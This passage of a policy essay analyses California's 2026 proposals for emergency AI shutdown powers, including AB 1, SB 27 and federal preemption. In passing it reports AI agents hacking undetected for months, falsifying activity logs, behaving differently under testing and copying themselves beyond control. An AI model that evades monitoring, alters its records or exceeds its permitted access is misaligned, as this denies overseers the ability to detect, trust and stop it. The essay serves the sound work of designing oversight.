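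But a shutdown switch helps only once someone notices the problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that detection depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. For hacking that went undetected for months, better monitoring would have helped more than a faster shutdown.

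California already has some remedies after an attack. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Bonta, who had been investigating the Hugging Face attack, has now sued OpenAI, alleging that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it is a slow way to stop an attack in progress.

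### What Newsom ordered in September

The September order did not regulate any model. It told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of at least four changes to state law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organizations work inside their labs and carry out periodic audits;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
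- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organization checking continually that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control.

The title of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) also states an aim to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch." The order did not specify who would control the switch. Its wording fits a developer-controlled shutdown capability, like the one in SB 1047, at least as well as it fits a state power to order a shutdown. The state power became explicit only in November.

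The order added continuing verification, which SB 1047 lacked. SB 1047 would have required annual audits but no rehearsals. In a useful check, the company would actually stop a training run and a public service, time each shutdown, and confirm that no backup copies or background agents were still working. Without a rehearsal, a company may learn during an emergency that its procedure depends on an engineer who is unavailable.

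### The auditors who would check the switch

California had just passed two laws on outside auditors. Webster (2026) reported in June, in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, that the lawmakers behind them wanted standards for independent assessments of AI systems. Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

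SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws help produce auditors people can trust. One of the questions in Newsom's order was whether to require frontier developers to use such auditors.

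Newsom gave the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations. The preparatory work under AB 1405 is due by December 1, 2027. Organizations cannot be certified until they can apply, so a rule requiring certified organizations to test shutdown switches is unlikely to take effect before the middle of 2027. A legislature that wanted to act sooner could require the switches first and verification later, but until verification began, it would have to rely on companies' own claims that their switches worked.

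### The November recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on November 18, covered much more than the September questions. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

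The agency recommended that developers have independently verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

The agency also wanted the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would slow the development of more capable models before anyone knew whether they were dangerous, whereas a shutdown order stops a model after something has gone wrong. A cap is therefore a much larger power, and the state would have to rely more on forecasts to justify using it.

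These are only recommendations, so no official can use them to shut anything down. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or to act under his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California governor has broad powers in a declared state of emergency, but a developer would probably dispute whether they include switching off a private company's software, which is a good reason to settle the question by statute.

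Commentators disagreed about how well developed the shutdown proposal was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authority. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk officers, criticized the Californian and federal proposals for undefined triggers, untested controls and weak oversight. Officials need to know before an emergency what evidence justifies an order, because they will have little time to argue about it afterward. RAND found that developers' own frameworks also lack a clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

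Newsom's support for these proposals is more of a reversal on regulation in general than on shutdown, which his 2024 veto message did not criticize. Baseline standards for every AI company would address his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and the incidents of 2026 provided some of the evidence he had wanted. But he had also objected to strict standards for basic uses of large models, and testing at every stage of development would burden developers more than anything in SB 1047. He leaves office in January 2027, so he is unlikely to have to decide whether to sign the resulting bills.

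Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, and Newsroom America quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety." That clearly commits him to independent checks, but not to every part of the shutdown proposal.

### The bills of December 2026

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. The most important for shutdown is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

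AB 1 therefore specifies who would issue an order. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that officials could use the orders to contain a critical safety incident or to obtain information about one. The scope of this power would then depend largely on how the law defines an incident. SB 53's definition may be too narrow for this purpose. Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold, and an official of the same office testified in August that the Hugging Face attack did not. AB 1 would widen the definition to include the summer's losses of control.

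The office would also learn of incidents sooner, because developers would have to report them within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, which might let the office check a company's account before acting on it.

A court would normally review the order after the state issued it. A company can generally ask a California court to review a state agency's order by petitioning for a writ of mandate, and the court can suspend the order while it considers the case. But a court could easily take weeks to decide an ordinary petition, and a shutdown could ruin a small developer by then, so an emergency law would do better to set its own short deadline for a hearing.

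AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a heavily funded company with little revenue could no longer avoid the strictest duties. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

Under the lower threshold, a company that used more than 10^25 operations of its own to fine-tune someone else's model would become a frontier developer, if AB 1 keeps SB 53's way of counting. This threshold is a third of the one in SB 1047, which also set a minimum cost of $10 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, and at 25 cents they would cost $2.5 million. Someone who spends $10,000 removing a model's refusals would still be far below the threshold.

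State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses the cap on AI self-improvement. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing they use for frontier research, delay or limit their internal use of models that automate AI research, and require them to spend a minimum share of their computing on reducing risk.

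Mowshowitz endorses both bills but calls SB 27 "a lot more aggressive" and expects good objections to it. One is that a limit set as a share of a company's computing would restrain the richest developers least. A company limited to 30 percent could double its permitted research by doubling its total computing.

Another bill, SB 11, would instead impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a proposal to make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. A developer's liability for an open-weight model would depend largely on whether "escape" includes a copy that the developer deliberately published and someone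 else then modified.

Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor of AB 1, and Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bill, though they do not speak for their companies. The legislature has not yet voted on any of these bills.

Voters could have created a similar power without the legislature. Initiative 25-0034 proposed a California AI Safety Commission that could issue emergency orders. The Legislative Analyst's Office described it as an independent state entity. The California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (February 4, 2026), describes seven appointed members with specified expertise. Companies would have to submit safety plans covering both job losses and loss of human control, and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities.

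The official summary allowed supporters to start collecting signatures, an early step toward the ballot. The initiative has evidently not become law, because two weeks after the November 2026 election the governor's office was still presenting emergency shutdown authority as a new proposal.

### A company's switch and a state's order

A company can act much faster than a state. In September 2026, OpenAI described an internal process that sends automated alerts to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify them. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous. Under AB 1, the state might not hear about an incident for 24 hours, and agents that can attack another company in an afternoon could finish before then.

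A state order is more useful when the company knows about the danger but disagrees that it should shut the model down. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue discovers that its main model sometimes attacks outside systems. Taking the model offline would cost about $27 million a day in sales. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a developer that ignores its own safety framework is $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue. The people whose systems the model might attack have no say in the decision, which is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company make it.

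Officials have their own biases. They could act too quickly because the public may blame them for a disaster they could have stopped, while the costs of an unnecessary shutdown are spread among thousands of businesses that may never complain together. Pressure from a large local employer could also make them act too slowly. They would know less about the model than its developer does, and the Office of Emergency Services has far more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with neural networks. Evaluators inside the labs would help fill this knowledge gap if they could reach state officials directly.

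If a company mistakenly decides to shut down a model, it loses revenue and its customers lose a service, but it can compensate them under its contracts. If a state mistakenly orders the shutdown, the company and its customers bear the loss from a decision they didn't make. Government agencies usually have broad immunity for discretionary regulatory decisions, so the company might never recover its money. A legislature could reduce the damage by making each order expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

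Neither power replaces the other, because a state order depends on the company having a working switch, and the company needs to be free to use it without waiting for the state. The European Union divides responsibility similarly. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures from the provider of a general-purpose model, including restricting the model or withdrawing it from the EU market.

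### Copies an order cannot stop

Open weights are the clearest limit on both powers. Once a model's weights are released, a state order to the developer would not affect copies on other people's computers, even within that state. RAND warns that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes an incident hard even to detect.

An order against an open-weight model is useful before release, when it can still keep the weights private. AB 1 would let the state suspend a release and would require the developer to assess catastrophic risk first. This power looks more like SB 1047's release ban than its shutdown duty. But officials would have to decide from test results, before the model had hurt anyone, and the developer would have good reason to demand a clear standard.

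A state might be able to stop a stolen copy, because a frontier model requires expensive hardware and the thief may rent it from a cloud company that would obey a shutdown order. The state would need authority over cloud companies as well as developers. SB 1047's shutdown requirement for data centers came closest to this, but it applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model. Even with a broader law, investigators would still have to find the copy, and a foreign government that stole the weights could run them on its own machines.

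A model that copied itself to outside computers would create much the same problem. RAND concludes that containing a loss of control will require advances in technical safety. Logs were falsified in the OpenAI incident, so a shutdown would need to be verified with particular care. If agents can alter records of their own activity, a dashboard showing that they have stopped is weak evidence that they have.

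A California court can order a company under its jurisdiction to do something at a data center in Texas, because the order binds the company wherever its machines are. If the company refused, the court could fine it. California has much less power over a foreign developer with no staff, property or customers in the state, and a strict law could encourage some companies to reduce their presence there.

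The hardest practical case is a hospital that depends on the model to read scans and check prescriptions. If the state ordered an immediate shutdown at night to prevent deaths, doctors might be able to return to older methods, but slowly and with fewer staff than they would once have had. Some patients could die as a result.

This is a good reason to have more than one kind of order. AB 1 separates training, use and release, so officials could halt a dangerous training run without interrupting the service that hospitals use. They could also let a hospital keep a restricted version while cutting off agents with internet access, or require the developer to switch everyone to an earlier model. The right order depends on the danger. For example, it would make no sense to keep the deployed model running for hospitals' benefit if that model were attacking them.

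A developer may not know whom a shutdown would endanger, because a hospital often buys its software from another company that uses the model. The state could keep a list of critical users and require hospitals to practice working without the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause, but a state emergency office could better coordinate the response.

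The switch also creates a security risk, because someone who stole its credentials or forged a convincing state order could disable many businesses at once. Developers would need a way to authenticate orders quickly, and an auditor should test that as well as the shutdown itself.

### Due process, speech and interstate commerce

The US Constitution bars states from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. An immediate shutdown would come before the hearing, but courts have allowed this in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld federal officials' power to halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because the law had specific standards and mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterward.

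A shutdown law could follow the same pattern. It would need to define the danger, require officials to put their reasons in writing, and guarantee a hearing within days. A law that let officials stop any model they considered unsafe would be much easier to challenge, so leaving the triggers undefined is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

The free speech objection is stronger against some orders than others. Developers can argue that weights are expression and that an order against publishing them is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely permit. Turning off a hosted model also affects the speech of the millions of people who use it to write and find information, even if the state has no interest in what they are writing.

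The usual reply is that the state may regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A state that halts a model because it is hacking power companies can make the same argument. The state would have serious difficulty defending a shutdown based on political opinions in the model's output, or on a danger that came only from information people read.

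In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An order against publishing weights would become useless in the same way if another developer released a comparable model.

Companies can also argue that one state should not decide whether people in the other 49 may use a model. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. California has a good precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

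But the pork law applied only to sales in California, whereas a national shutdown would affect a hospital in Ohio that buys its service from a company in Virginia. California would have a stronger case if the developer were based there, or if blocking users in the state would not protect Californians. Blocking local users would be enough if the model was giving them dangerous medical advice, but it would not stop agents that could attack a California power company from anywhere.

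### What federal law could change

Congress can override a state shutdown power by passing a law within its constitutional authority. A president has much less power to do so alone. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on Commerce Clause grounds. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a federal law to preempt state rules. The order did not repeal any state law, so California could still enact AB 1, but it should expect a lawsuit.

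A later federal order, from June 2026, deals with the security risks of advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it asks companies to join a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days to examine certain models before wider release. The review does not require companies to stop anything, so it does little of what a shutdown law would do.

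The draft Great American AI Act is a greater threat to California's plans, though nobody had formally introduced the bipartisan proposal in Congress as of early December. Newsweek reports that it would preempt, for three years after enactment, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. That wording would almost certainly cover an order to suspend training, as well as SB 27's limits on research. An order to stop a finished model from operating might survive, because a court could treat it as regulating use.

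Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which sponsors AB 1 and SB 27, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, the draft's three-year suspension of state rules on development would cover the period when supporters of those rules consider them most necessary, so Congress would need to replace them with something effective.

Anthropic has proposed giving the decision to a judge. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

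Requiring a court order first protects a developer from a careless or politically motivated official. It need not be very slow, because judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day. The larger difficulty is that the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent while most of the evidence was inside the company, and the model could keep running until the judge was persuaded. Under AB 1, the model would stop first and the company would have to go to court to restart it. A reasonable compromise would let officials order a very short shutdown on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

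A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. A federal order would avoid the Commerce Clause problem and could apply nationwide, but it would be no more effective than a state order against downloaded copies.

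These measures would affect state liability rules less than they would affect state shutdown powers. Ordinary negligence law applies to every business, so it does not "specifically" regulate model development. A new state law requiring AI developers to take special care over fine-tuned versions would be more vulnerable to these measures.

| Federal measure | State shutdown orders | State liability for modified models |
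|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | Still possible, but likely to face a federal lawsuit | Ordinary negligence law largely unaffected; new AI-specific rules could face a lawsuit |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Orders to stop training probably preempted for three years; orders to stop use less clear | Ordinary negligence law probably survives; special duties during development probably do not |
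| Anthropic's leaked draft | Depends on the promised rewrite; a state order without a court would fit poorly with its approach | Depends on the promised rewrite |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Could coexist with a federal power unless Congress provided otherwise or the orders conflicted | A federal shutdown power would not by itself displace negligence claims |

If both a state and the federal government could order shutdowns, their orders could conflict. California might order a developer to stop a model that a federal agency was using to defend computer networks, while the Secretary of Homeland Security might want it to keep running. Federal law would normally prevail if the Secretary had legal authority to require that. But a power to order shutdowns does not obviously include a power to forbid them, so Congress would need to settle this before such a conflict arose.
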